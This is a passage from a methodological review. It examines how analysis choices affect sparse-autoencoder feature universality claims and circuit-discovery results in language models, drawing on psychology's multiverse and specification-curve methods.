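The null baseline randomly re-pairs the features that survived the filters, but it does not repeat the selection. To repeat it, the researchers would have to misalign the two models' texts, search again for the most correlated partners, apply the same filters and then calculate SVCCA and RSA.

This omission is less serious because the researchers selected pairs by their activations but scored them by their decoder directions. Well-matched activations do not guarantee a high score, and the researchers point out that a set of pairs with a mean activation correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA of only 0.03. Chance matches are therefore unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.70 against 0.009.

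Features paired by their activations could score higher than randomly paired ones because they share a property simpler than meaning, such as how often they fire. Suppose that in both dictionaries, frequently firing features point in one general direction and rarely firing features point in another. Pairing by activations would match frequent features with frequent ones, and this shared pattern would raise the SVCCA score even if no concepts matched. A full shuffle destroys the pattern, so the real pairs would score higher. A stricter null would shuffle features only among others that fire about equally often. For their tests on topics such as emotions and countries, the researchers suggest a comparison with the same number of correlated pairs chosen without regard to topic.

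The number of features left after filtering also changes the chance score. In the topic tests on the Pythia models, random pairings had an average SVCCA of 0.05 with 228 features and 0.15 with 24, so each filtered set needs its own baseline.

They also compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with SAEs trained on a version of the model with random weights. Similarity was low, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. This suggests that training changes the features, but it does not show how similar two random models would be to each other. The 1% is also not far below the 2–4% of pairs that survived for SAEs the researchers trained themselves on ordinary models.

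What the result supports depends on how we read the claim:

- **The selected pairs correspond better than random ones.** The gap between 0.70 and 0.009 is strong evidence for this.
- **The selected features have a similar arrangement in both models.** SVCCA supports this for their main directions, but RSA gives only weak support for their distances.
- **The feature spaces as a whole are similar.** The filtered scores do not establish this, because they leave out about 80% of pairs, or 93% for Llama.
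- **The models share most of their individual features.** The study did not test this, and a correlation of 0.1 is far too low to identify two features as the same.

The researchers mostly defend the narrower readings. They write that only subsets of the feature spaces show signs of universality, that many other subsets are dissimilar, and that SAEs do not capture shared features consistently. They are less careful in the abstract, where they report high similarity for "SAE feature spaces across various LLMs".

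### When a filter belongs to the claim

A filter is part of the claim if it defines which features the claim covers and does not depend on whether they match. For example, "Among features that fire on at least one in 10,000 tokens, 60% have a match" is a clear statement about common features, and it becomes misleading only if shortened to "60% of features have a match". If a filter keeps 20% of features and 80% of those match, the share of the whole dictionary that matches could be anywhere from 16% to 96%, depending on how many of the excluded features match.

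A filter biases a result toward a conclusion when it excludes data for disagreeing with that conclusion. One example is leaving out layer 0 because its similarity was not significant. Requiring paired features to share top tokens has the same effect if the claim is that the features have the same meaning, because it removes the pairs most likely to contradict the claim. The same requirement is reasonable for choosing pairs for a different test, such as whether features with similar meanings also have similar effects on the output.

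The punctuation filter is harder to classify. Information about earlier words can collect at a punctuation mark, so two features that both fire on "!" might represent names in one model and food in the other. The researchers give this as a reason for dropping such pairs, but they also suggest that a larger and more varied text might produce better matches for these features. If it did, the filter would be compensating for a weakness in the matching method, but if the features still had no matches, it would be hiding a real difference between the models. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison without the filter on millions of tokens, to see whether the punctuation features match as well as the others.

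## The methods psychology developed for flexible analysis

Most of the studies described so far varied one choice at a time, but a universality study has to make all the choices at once. Psychologists have worked on the same problem since at least 2011 and have developed two methods for it, multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis. They still disagree about what conclusions the results can support.

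### How four ordinary choices raise the false-positive rate

A false positive is a finding of an effect that does not exist. Psychologists usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no effect, is below 0.05. This limits the false positive rate to 5%, but only if the researcher would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like.

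Simmons and colleagues simulated researchers with more freedom. They generated random data with no effect, starting from 20 observations in each of two conditions, and counted how often at least one of several reasonable analyses was significant. They used 15,000 simulated samples for each situation:

| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Test two outcome measures and their average | 9.5% |
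| Add 10 observations per condition if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Together, the four freedoms produce a much higher error rate than the roughly 36% expected if they were independent sources of error, because their options multiply. Three ways to measure the outcome, two sample sizes, three ways to handle gender and four ways to compare the conditions make 72 possible analyses.

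Repeated testing alone can greatly increase the false positive rate. A researcher who starts with 10 observations per condition, tests again after each new one, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 observations gets a false positive 22% of the time. Someone who keeps adding SAE seeds until a difference between two models appears is doing the same thing.

Simmons and colleagues also produced a false positive with real people. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song. When they adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040), although a song cannot change anyone's age.

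Gelman and Loken pointed out that the false-positive rate can rise even if a researcher runs only one test. Suppose she plots two independent outcomes and tests only the one with the larger difference. The false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, the same as if she had tested both and reported the better one. In *Questions about too good to be true*, Gelman (2014) raised this concern about a study whose choices of cases, comparisons and colours were not preregistered.

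### What happens when many analysts use the same data

Simulations can show how much damage flexibility could do, but not how much competent researchers differ in practice. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse* (Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, or from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to almost triple the odds. Twenty teams found a significant effect in the expected direction.

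Some of this spread came from teams answering different questions. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman report in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that a later re-analysis found much less variation in the results once it excluded analyses that were not plausibly estimating the same quantity.

One dataset might also be an unusually bad case. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and gave the original data to at least five independent analysts per claim. Of the 504 re-analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

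Agreement on the size of the effect was lower. Only 34% of the re-analyses with a comparable estimate came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, rising to 57% if the permitted difference is 0.20. The new estimates were also smaller on average, with a mean of 0.49 compared with 0.73 in the original papers. Either the original authors favoured large effects or the re-analysts favoured small ones, but we cannot determine which from the data.

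For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst reached the original conclusion. If each re-analysis had a 74% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, we would expect this for only about 22 claims, so disagreements clustered in certain studies. Neither large samples nor the analysts' self-rated expertise made agreement more likely. Aczel and colleagues caution that five analysts may not cover the full range of defensible results. They also excluded studies whose original results they could not reproduce, so the claims they tested may be more robust than average.

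### Multiverse analysis step by step

A many-analyst project depends on finding willing analysts, and each contributes only one combination of choices. In a multiverse analysis, a single team runs all the combinations it considers defensible. Rohrer and colleagues trace the name to a 2016 article that Gelman co-wrote. It re-examined a claim that single women are less religious on fertile days of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships are more religious. The analysis had five steps:

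1. **List the choices and their options.** For the first of the study's two surveys, there were five ways to define fertile days, two ways to estimate when the next period would start, three ways to classify relationships, three rules on irregular cycles and two rules on uncertain dates. Where possible, the options came from the original researchers' own publications.
2. **Combine them.** This gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 60 contradict themselves, leaving 120.
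3. **Run the same test on all 120 versions of the data.**
4. **Report all the results.** The published p-value was 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 were below 0.05.
5. **Find the choices that matter.** In the second survey, 88 of 210 combinations were significant. Most of the significant results disappeared if women who were dating one partner counted as being in a relationship.

The fifth step also suggests how to improve the next study. The questionnaire had a single answer for "dating or involved with only one partner", so nobody could tell which group those women belonged in. A clearer question would have removed the choice of how to classify them and reduced the 210 combinations to 70.

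### Specification curves and the joint test

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed a standard plot for such results and a test of the whole set. They include a specification only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another one. For example, log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) are both valid ways to transform a variable, but including both would count one analysis twice.

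They applied the method to a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously, and found 1,728 reasonable specifications. A specification curve plots the estimates in order of size, with marks below each one showing which options produced it. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more, and 37 estimates were statistically significant. Negative estimates appeared only under an unusual combination of choices, such as ignoring the year and using the logarithm of the damage in dollars.

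It is hard to judge 37 significant results out of 1,728 by eye, because the specifications use the same data and tend to succeed or fail together. The joint test deals with this by rerunning the entire curve on data that contain no effect:

1. Shuffle the names among the hurricanes and leave everything else unchanged.
2. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data.
3. Summarise the curve in one number, such as how many results are significant.
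4. Repeat with new shuffles, 500 times in all.
5. Calculate the share of shuffled curves that are at least as extreme as the real one. This is the p-value for the whole curve.

Of the 500 shuffled curves, 425 had at least 37 significant results (p = 0.85), so the real names predicted deaths no better than random ones. Almost all the estimates (1,704 of 1,728) were in the predicted direction, but this was not unusual among the shuffled curves either (p = 0.16).

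The same test can support a claim. In an experiment with fictitious job applications, applicants with distinctively Black names received significantly fewer replies in 85 of 90 specifications, and the test gave p < 0.002. The evidence was weaker for a second claim, that these applicants benefited less from a better CV. The p-value was 0.03 when the curve was summarised by its median estimate, but 0.13 or 0.16 with the other two summaries that Simonsohn and colleagues used. Researchers should therefore choose the summary before they see the curve.

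Comparing the share of significant results with 5% is misleading when specifications tend to give the same result, because a high share is then more likely to occur by chance. The Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility* gives an example from research on birth order, where about 10% of specifications were significant for one personality trait. If there were 100 independent specifications, 10 or more would be significant by chance only about 3% of the time. If the 100 formed 20 groups of five, and all five in a group always gave the same result, this would happen 26% of the time. The birth-order researchers used 500 shuffled datasets to estimate how many of their own specifications would be significant by chance.

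The joint test also gives some protection against faulty specifications. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) reports a simulation in which five regressions each had a false-positive rate above 40% because the data violated their assumptions. A joint test of all five had a false-positive rate at or just above 5%, because the faulty regressions produced spurious results in the simulated null data as well as in the original data. Gröger and colleagues relied on the same principle when they repeated the whole search over layers for every shuffle.

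### Which analyses belong in the set?

Both methods assume that the options are about equally good. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue that researchers rarely check this. Options can differ in how accurately they measure a concept, which effect they estimate, or how much statistical power they have. The two authors think researchers should use only one option if it is clearly better than the others. If nobody knows which is better, researchers can include them all but should describe the analysis as exploratory.

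One of their examples is Orben and Przybylski's study of adolescents' well-being and use of digital technology. One of its questionnaires had 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, so about 80% of the variation in scores was signal. The multiverse also included more than 15,000 shortened versions, some with only one item and a reliability of about 0.14. If the true correlation with a perfectly measured variable were 0.30, we would expect to observe 0.27 with the full questionnaire but only 0.11 with a single item. Adding thousands of short versions therefore makes an effect look smaller than it is.

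Including a few poor options can make most of the analyses in a multiverse inferior. Suppose a researcher treats five two-way choices as arbitrary, although each has one clearly better option. Only 1 of the 32 combinations (3%) uses the better option throughout, and with three options per choice, only 0.4% do. The median result would mostly describe inferior analyses. A researcher could also deliberately make a universality claim look fragile by adding undertrained dictionaries and tiny text samples, or robust by adding many near-copies of a favourable analysis.

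Simonsohn and colleagues accept that only experts can choose which analyses to include and that experts will disagree, but argue that a specification curve at least separates disagreement about which analyses are valid from selective reporting within an agreed set. Critics of the hurricane study objected to how it handled extreme storms and damage costs. But even with both choices unchanged, changing almost any other choice made the effect non-significant, so readers could judge the claim without settling that dispute.

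This reply does not always work. Orben and Przybylski concluded from their specification curve that any association between well-being and technology use was small. Twenge and colleagues objected to some of the choices, ran their own curve on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between girls' social media use and well-being.

The two teams' conclusions also concern different quantities: one is about technology in general, and the other is about girls and social media. Rohrer and colleagues consider mixing such quantities a central weakness of many multiverses. They call the quantity an analysis is meant to estimate its estimand. There is no reason to expect analyses with different estimands to agree. For example, a multiverse that pooled the CKA score of 0.91 and the CCA score of 0.09 from the earlier eleven-direction example would make it seem highly uncertain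 whether the networks are similar. Each version of a universality claim therefore needs its own multiverse.

Even in a well-chosen set of specifications, the share that supports a conclusion is not the probability that the conclusion is true. Suppose a multiverse contains one measure that favours universality and one that does not, so support is 50%. Adding two slight variants of the first measure raises support to 75% without any change in the networks. Rohrer and colleagues describe the alternative of treating every result from a justified specification as possible, however rare. They concede that this is unattractive to researchers who want a clear answer.

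They think multiverse analysis works best for criticism, where it shows what a study could have found if the researchers had made other plausible choices. For that purpose it can even include different estimands, as long as researchers might have switched between them. They are more doubtful about using it to find the right answer. On this view, a multiverse is a good way to test whether a published universality claim depends on its cut-off, but a much less suitable way to estimate the true share of features that two models have in common.

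### Effects of a choice that do not replicate

A multiverse analysis of one dataset may identify the choice that changed the result most, but the same choice may not matter in another dataset. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues tested this with ten projects in which many laboratories had repeated the same experiment under a common protocol. The projects included 294 studies, counting each outcome separately. The researchers varied the rules for excluding participants and calculating scores, which typically gave thousands of results per study.

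Although the laboratories had followed the same protocol, the choices affected their results differently. In a project on self-control, the required accuracy on the main task had the largest effect in one laboratory, while the rule for outliers had the largest effect in another. The most likely explanation is chance, because each rule removes a few participants, and in a small sample the estimate depends on which ones are removed. But the spread of results was not reliably narrower in larger samples. The standard deviation of the results was typically about 0.11 in standardised units, and in the most extreme case, the choices changed the estimate by 1.27.

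In 205 of the 294 studies, no combination gave a significant result in the predicted direction. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues suggest that turning a null result into a significant one may be harder than many people expect. Simmons and colleagues found a higher rate, 61%, but their simulated researcher could also switch outcomes, collect more data and drop conditions. Different exclusion rules mostly keep the same participants, so their results are highly correlated. The remaining 30% are still a concern, because most of the projects found no overall effect, and without an effect, a single two-sided test would be significant in the predicted direction only 2.5% of the time.

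### What carries over to interpretability

Machine-learning researchers have borrowed these methods. In 2022, Bell and colleagues used multiverse analysis to examine disputed claims about how to train neural networks, with a surrogate model to save computation. In 2023, researchers in algorithmic fairness varied the design decisions behind a prediction system and measured how its fairness scores changed. Both projects studied how choices affect a performance score. That problem is closer to psychology's than the search for shared features is.

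Interpretability researchers can easily rerun a multiverse analysis on new text and new SAE seeds, whereas a psychologist who finds that an outlier rule matters may have to recruit hundreds of people to check. In an invented example with four pairs of dictionaries, lowering the cut-off raises the share of matched features by 14, 16, 15 and 13 percentage points, while switching to another text collection changes it by 5, −4, 1 and −2 points. Only the cut-off has a consistent effect, but a researcher with only the first pair would have thought that both choices mattered.

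This advantage is much smaller for model seeds. Because SAE seeds are easy to run, it is also tempting to keep running them until the result looks right, so researchers should fix the number of seeds in advance.

Interpretability researchers can also check some specifications against a known answer, which psychologists can rarely do. They can create artificial data from known features and see which settings recover those features, as Song's and Gerasimov's teams did. A specification that fails this test is a poor candidate for the multiverse, though one that passes may still fail on a real model.

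The joint test needs more adaptation because universality studies often report a similarity score or a match rate without a p-value. Researchers could summarise the specification curve by its median match rate instead of counting significant results. To build a null distribution for two separately trained models, they would shuffle the inputs so that they no longer line up across the models, and rerun every specification after each shuffle. They would not need to retrain the SAEs, since each one learns from a single model's activations, but 1,024 specifications and 500 shuffles would still require 512,000 comparisons. Shuffling the inputs would change nothing for two dictionaries from the same model matched by decoder direction, so the null distribution in that case would have to come from random directions or from SAEs trained on a network with random weights.

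We would also learn little from passing the joint test. In the comparison by Gröger and colleagues, all 204 pairs of vision and language models were more similar than chance, so the null hypothesis of no relationship is easy to reject. To evaluate a claim about amount, such as that two models share at least 60% of their features, readers need to know how widely the estimates vary and which specifications produce estimates below 60%.

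The biggest difference from psychology is that an analysis choice can change which features a study finds as well as its estimate. Every specification in the hurricane study estimated extra deaths from the same kind of event. In an SAE study, a new seed or width produces a new dictionary, and even with the dictionaries fixed, a different similarity measure can select different features. Suppose two specifications each match 400 of the same 1,000 features. Both give 40% and look identical on a specification curve, but the two sets of 400 could be the same or have no features in common. If the sets were unrelated, we would expect them to share about 160 features.

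Researchers therefore need to compare the matched features themselves as well as the match rates. This is straightforward if the specifications use the same dictionaries. If they don't, researchers first have to match features between the dictionaries, which requires another similarity measure and another cut-off. The mean of two estimates of extra deaths is a reasonable summary, but averaging does not avoid the problem here because two different lists of features, or two different circuits, have no meaningful average.

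## A multiverse analysis carried out on circuit discovery

Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* covered 15,840 analysis specifications for one behaviour of one model. Circuits cannot be averaged, so Mahale turned each one into a short standard statement and counted how often two analyses gave different statements. Fewer than half of the specifications produced a statement, and only 41% of those gave the most common one.

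### How circuit discovery works

Circuit discovery treats a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feedforward blocks. An edge joins two nodes if the earlier one's output is part of the later one's input. Researchers look for a small subset of edges that is enough to produce a behaviour.

The most studied behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". A typical search has five steps:

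1. Run the model on the normal prompt and record its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that lacks the necessary information. For IOI, this can be a sentence with three different names, so that no name is the right answer.
3. Run the normal prompt again, but replace what one edge carries with its value from the corrupted run, and measure how much the output changes.
4. Do this for every edge and keep those with the largest effects.
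5. Test the circuit by replacing everything outside it and checking whether the model still gives the right answer.

The algorithm ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose replacement changes the output by less than a threshold. Testing edges individually is slow, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − normal activation) × gradient of the output score

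EAP's estimate can be inaccurate when the score does not change linearly with the activation. Suppose the score is the activation minus 1, or zero if that is negative, and the activation falls from 3 to 0. The score falls by 2, but the gradient at the starting point is 1, so EAP estimates a fall of 3. The variant EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. Here the gradient is 1 for two-thirds of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimated fall is 2, which is correct.

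### Choosing the ablation, the metric and the size

Ablation removes an activation's information by replacing the activation with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on a corrupted prompt (resample ablation). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that this choice can determine which circuit is correct. They used a tiny model compiled from a short program, so its algorithm was known. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One of its edges carries each character's position to an attention head, and these positions are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces them with identical values, which makes the edge seem unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys them and makes it seem essential.

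An earlier study had judged three discovery algorithms imperfect on this model because they didn't fully recover the circuit required under zero ablation. But all three used or approximated resample ablation. Miller and colleagues adjusted two of them to work on edges and compared the results of all three with the circuit required under resample ablation. All three recovered that circuit perfectly.

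Researchers also choose whether to ablate whole components or single edges. If they test a circuit by keeping every output of each of its components, information can flow along edges that the discovery algorithm did not select. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this raised the accuracy of one set of edges in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model by 85 percentage points.

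The metric is the score used to judge the output. For IOI it is often the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Other metrics include the difference in probability and the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's. The result also depends on whether the percentage recovered is calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. The circuit recovers 80% of the average logit difference (2 out of 2.5), but the average of the percentages for each prompt (50% and 200%) is 125%.

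Finally, researchers decide how many edges to keep, either directly or by setting a threshold. A larger circuit usually reproduces the model's behaviour better but explains less, and no rule sets the right balance. In experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, moving ACDC's threshold one step up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three.

### Earlier evidence that circuits depend on the method

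Miller and colleagues compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then retested the best-known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Under other combinations of ablation type, nodes or edges, and token positions, the score could be above 100% or below 0%, which would mean that the circuit prefers the wrong name. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with edges at specific token positions, had a median score well above 100%.

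That work kept the circuit fixed and changed the test, whereas Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the discovery, using EAP-IG on 100 random resamples of the same prompts. The average Jaccard overlap between the circuits' edges was 0.56 across all their models and tasks, and 0.67 for IOI in GPT-2 small. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. GPT-2 small scored 1.00 on subject–verb agreement, but this is weak evidence of stability because the circuits they list for that task under the same settings contain a single edge.

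Changing the settings had a larger effect. For IOI in GPT-2 small, one variant of EAP-IG gave a circuit with 5 edges, and another gave one with 20. The two circuits looked about equally good, since they disagreed with the full model on 10% and 11% of prompts, but they shared only one edge, an overlap of 0.04. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one setting gave a circuit that also shared only one edge with the most typical circuit, an overlap of 0.07. The Llama circuits were also poor explanations, since they disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts or more.

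In a larger test on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the task of predicting a later year than the one in the prompt. Of 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, so most of each circuit depended on the settings.

Part of the variation comes from the prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits formed two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between groups. A circuit averaged over all the templates may therefore combine two circuits that the model uses separately. They also changed EAP-IG to weight the gradient at each step according to how much the activation changes during that step. This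 made circuits at least as stable as before when they resampled the data, but it can't remove a real difference between templates.

### Mahale's 15,840 specifications

These studies show that circuits change, but a researcher's conclusion might stay the same. If two circuits have different edges but both lie in the late layers, the claim that the circuit is in the late layers would hold for either one. Mahale tested the conclusions as well as the circuits.

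The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation on how those systems reach decisions, and circuits are one possible source of evidence. This requirement led Mahale to ask whether two competent analysts who examined the same system with the same tool would file the same statement.

The study used GPT-2 small and the IOI task. It varied seven choices, including the type of ablation, the metric and the random seed, and took every option from a published implementation. A threshold rule selected the size of each circuit, from 10 to 10,000 edges. A fixed program then converted each circuit into a structured statement that included the circuit's layer band and size class. Mahale preregistered the specifications and the main criteria before the full run. Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement.

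Two numbers summarise the disagreement. Let N be the number of specifications that gave a statement and n_c the number that gave statement c:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

modal share = (largest n_c) / N

The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different statements. With many specifications, it is almost exactly one minus the sum of the squared shares. If four statements have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the flip rate is 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 70%, and the modal share is 40%.

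Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2% (95% interval 72.5% to 73.8%) and a modal share of 41.1%. About 3.7 equally common statements would give the same flip rate. Of the two most common statements Mahale found, one placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers, so a researcher who ran a single specification could have published either.

Under Mahale's proposed rule, a statement is fit to file if its modal share is at least 1 − α, where α is the proportion of dissenting analyses that a regulator will tolerate. A statement with a modal share of 41.1% would be fit to file only if the regulator tolerated dissent from almost 59% of analyses.

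Standardising the metric reduced the flip rate more than standardising any of the other six choices, but only to 59.4%. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if researchers agreed to use one metric.

### How circuit size distorts the flip rate

Circuit size had a larger effect than any of the seven choices. It resulted from the threshold rule and was also part of the statement, so two circuits in the same layers could count as a disagreement because one was larger. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1% (interval 25.5% to 28.6%).

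Mahale also ran the analysis on random circuits of each size. These are the flip rates at a medium level of detail in the statement:

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
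| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

About 21% of specification pairs have circuits of the same size, and these pairs disagree about 27% of the time. Since the overall disagreement rate is 73%, pairs with circuits of different sizes must disagree about 85% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from pairs whose circuits differ in size. This is a problem for anyone who files such a statement, because size depends on defensible choices, but it is weaker evidence that analysts disagree about where the behaviour is.

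The 27% figure is close to an average of two extremes, because nearly nine in ten of the same-size pairs come from circuits with either 10 edges, where the flip rate is 45%, or 10,000 edges, where it is 0%. Few of the sizes in between had a flip rate near 27%. The perfect agreement at 5,000 edges and above is not reassuring, because random circuits of those sizes also agree perfectly. A circuit with 10,000 edges contains nearly a third of the edges that Méloux and colleagues count in GPT-2 small, and the statement is too coarse to distinguish one such circuit from another.

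Discovered circuits are more stable than random ones at every size from 10 to 200 edges. Averaging the random circuits' rates with the same weights as for the discovered ones gives about 42%, compared with 27% for the discovered ones. But when the sizes are pooled, random circuits appear more stable. Mahale attributes this to the large random circuits, which all received the same statement from 1,000 edges upwards. We would expect this, because a large random sample of edges is spread over the layers in nearly the same way each time. Discovered circuits of 1,000 or 2,000 edges were still divided among three statements.

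At fixed sizes, discovery algorithms find something consistent in small circuits. The pooled comparison hides this and makes the algorithms look less consistent than picking edges at random. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits are more consistent, but this doesn't make them better explanations, since circuits without any specific structure can also produce consistent statements.

Bayat Makou and colleagues had a similar problem when they pooled results from models of different sizes. The share of edges common to all their conditions correlated with circuit size at 0.96 across models, but at an average of only 0.01 within each model. A multiverse analysis should therefore report results for each size as well as the pooled figure whenever its specifications select objects of different sizes, including sets of matched features.

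### The specifications that gave no statement

The other 8,279 specifications, or 52%, produced no statement. One cause was a software fault that stopped one of the library's seven documented discovery objectives (the quantities that a search tries to optimise) from running on the library's own standard task. Mahale had fixed the rules in advance and did not repair anything that failed.

This was the right decision for a preregistered study, but the missing results could have changed the answer. About 3,108 specifications supported the most common statement. Its share would have been 72% if every discarded specification had also supported it, and 20% if none had. Specifications were also discarded more often for some metrics than for others, so the flip rate gives more weight to metrics that more often produced a usable circuit. The result describes the specifications that worked, and an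 analyst whose first choice failed would probably have switched to one of those.

### Could different circuits implement one mechanism?

A network may have several routes for the same information, and a discovery algorithm that removes redundant edges may keep a different route each time. The circuits would then differ even if the mechanism were the same. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* supports part of this argument. It uses a search that penalises overlap with circuits already found, and reports that one task can have several distinct circuits that are all sparse, complete and faithful to the model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* similarly reports that different attention heads can take over parts of an algorithm during training while the algorithm stays the same.

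Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the idea on a copying task. Given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model has to predict D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times for each condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs for the same condition, yet a circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's data as on its own.

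Circuits from different bands also differed more than circuits from the same band, but two tests suggest that the models copy rare and common words in similar ways. Edges found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. When the researchers replaced internal activations from one band with those from another, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. They also trained small networks that used different components for two rules, and their method detected the difference. This makes it less likely that they missed separate mechanisms in the main experiment, although they did not examine differences between token positions or between features within a component.

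Mahale replies that the circuits in the multiverse behave differently and so are not interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but almost all of this agreement was due to chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement).

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because circuits that use the same mechanism can still agree no more often than chance. Suppose two such circuits are each right 95% of the time, and their errors come from independent noise added by ablation. They would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of prompts, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa would be zero. Circuits can also disagree because they don't perform the task. The least accurate group in Mahale's study was right only 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing if "right" means preferring the correct name to the other one. Disagreement between such circuits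 wouldn't be evidence of how many mechanisms the model has.

The same problem affects one argument on the other side. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of individual examples in all but the smallest model. But their circuits were right about 86–96% of the time on average, and circuits making independent errors at those rates would agree on roughly 76–92% of examples. Their stronger evidence is that circuits transfer between conditions and that activations can be exchanged.

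Mahale also cites a median Jaccard overlap of 4% between circuits, but differences in size limit how high the overlap can be. A circuit of 10 edges can't have an overlap above 0.1% with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all 10. Given the number of specifications at each size, about 47% of all pairs could not have an overlap above 4%, whatever edges they contained. If the median covers all pairs, it is weak evidence of how similar circuits of the same size are.

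The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used one algorithm and tuned its threshold to balance size against faithfulness, whereas Mahale varied both the method and the circuit size, the latter by a factor of a thousand. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG at the same circuit sizes as ACDC, it recovered only 2–15% of the original accuracy in models above 160 million parameters, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. Some of the disagreement in a wide multiverse may therefore come from circuits that perform poorly.

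Even if the objection holds, a claim about location such as "GPT-2 small does this in its early layers" is still unreliable if the same mechanism can appear as an early-layer circuit under one analysis and a late-layer circuit under another. The two circuits may even be successive parts of one pathway. Researchers could test this by taking accurate circuits of the same size from each group, removing one at a time from the full model, and checking whether the other still works. If both are necessary, they are more likely to be parts of one process than alternative routes.

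One practical response is to combine analyses. *The Parliament in the Model* (Parekh) proposes CIRCUS, a method that looks for consensus among an ensemble of circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a majority vote over repeated runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Voting works well against random variation between runs. It is less suitable when the settings measure different things, as zero and resample ablation do, because the majority then depends on how many settings of each kind the researcher includes.

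### One model, one task and a coarse statement

Mahale's results come only from GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Larger models have more layers and components, which leaves more room for disagreement, but Mahale does not predict whether their flip rates would be higher. Mahale preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M, with 924 combinations and three seeds instead of five, but had not run it when the paper appeared. The 73.2% figure therefore covers one model and one task, and it would be a mistake to use it as an estimate for circuit discovery in general.

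The flip rate also depends on how detailed the statement is. A program that reported only "the model uses attention heads" might never give two different answers, while one that listed every edge would almost always give different ones. Layer bands are a reasonable compromise because papers often make claims at that level, but two almost identical circuits can get different statements if they fall on either side of a boundary between bands.

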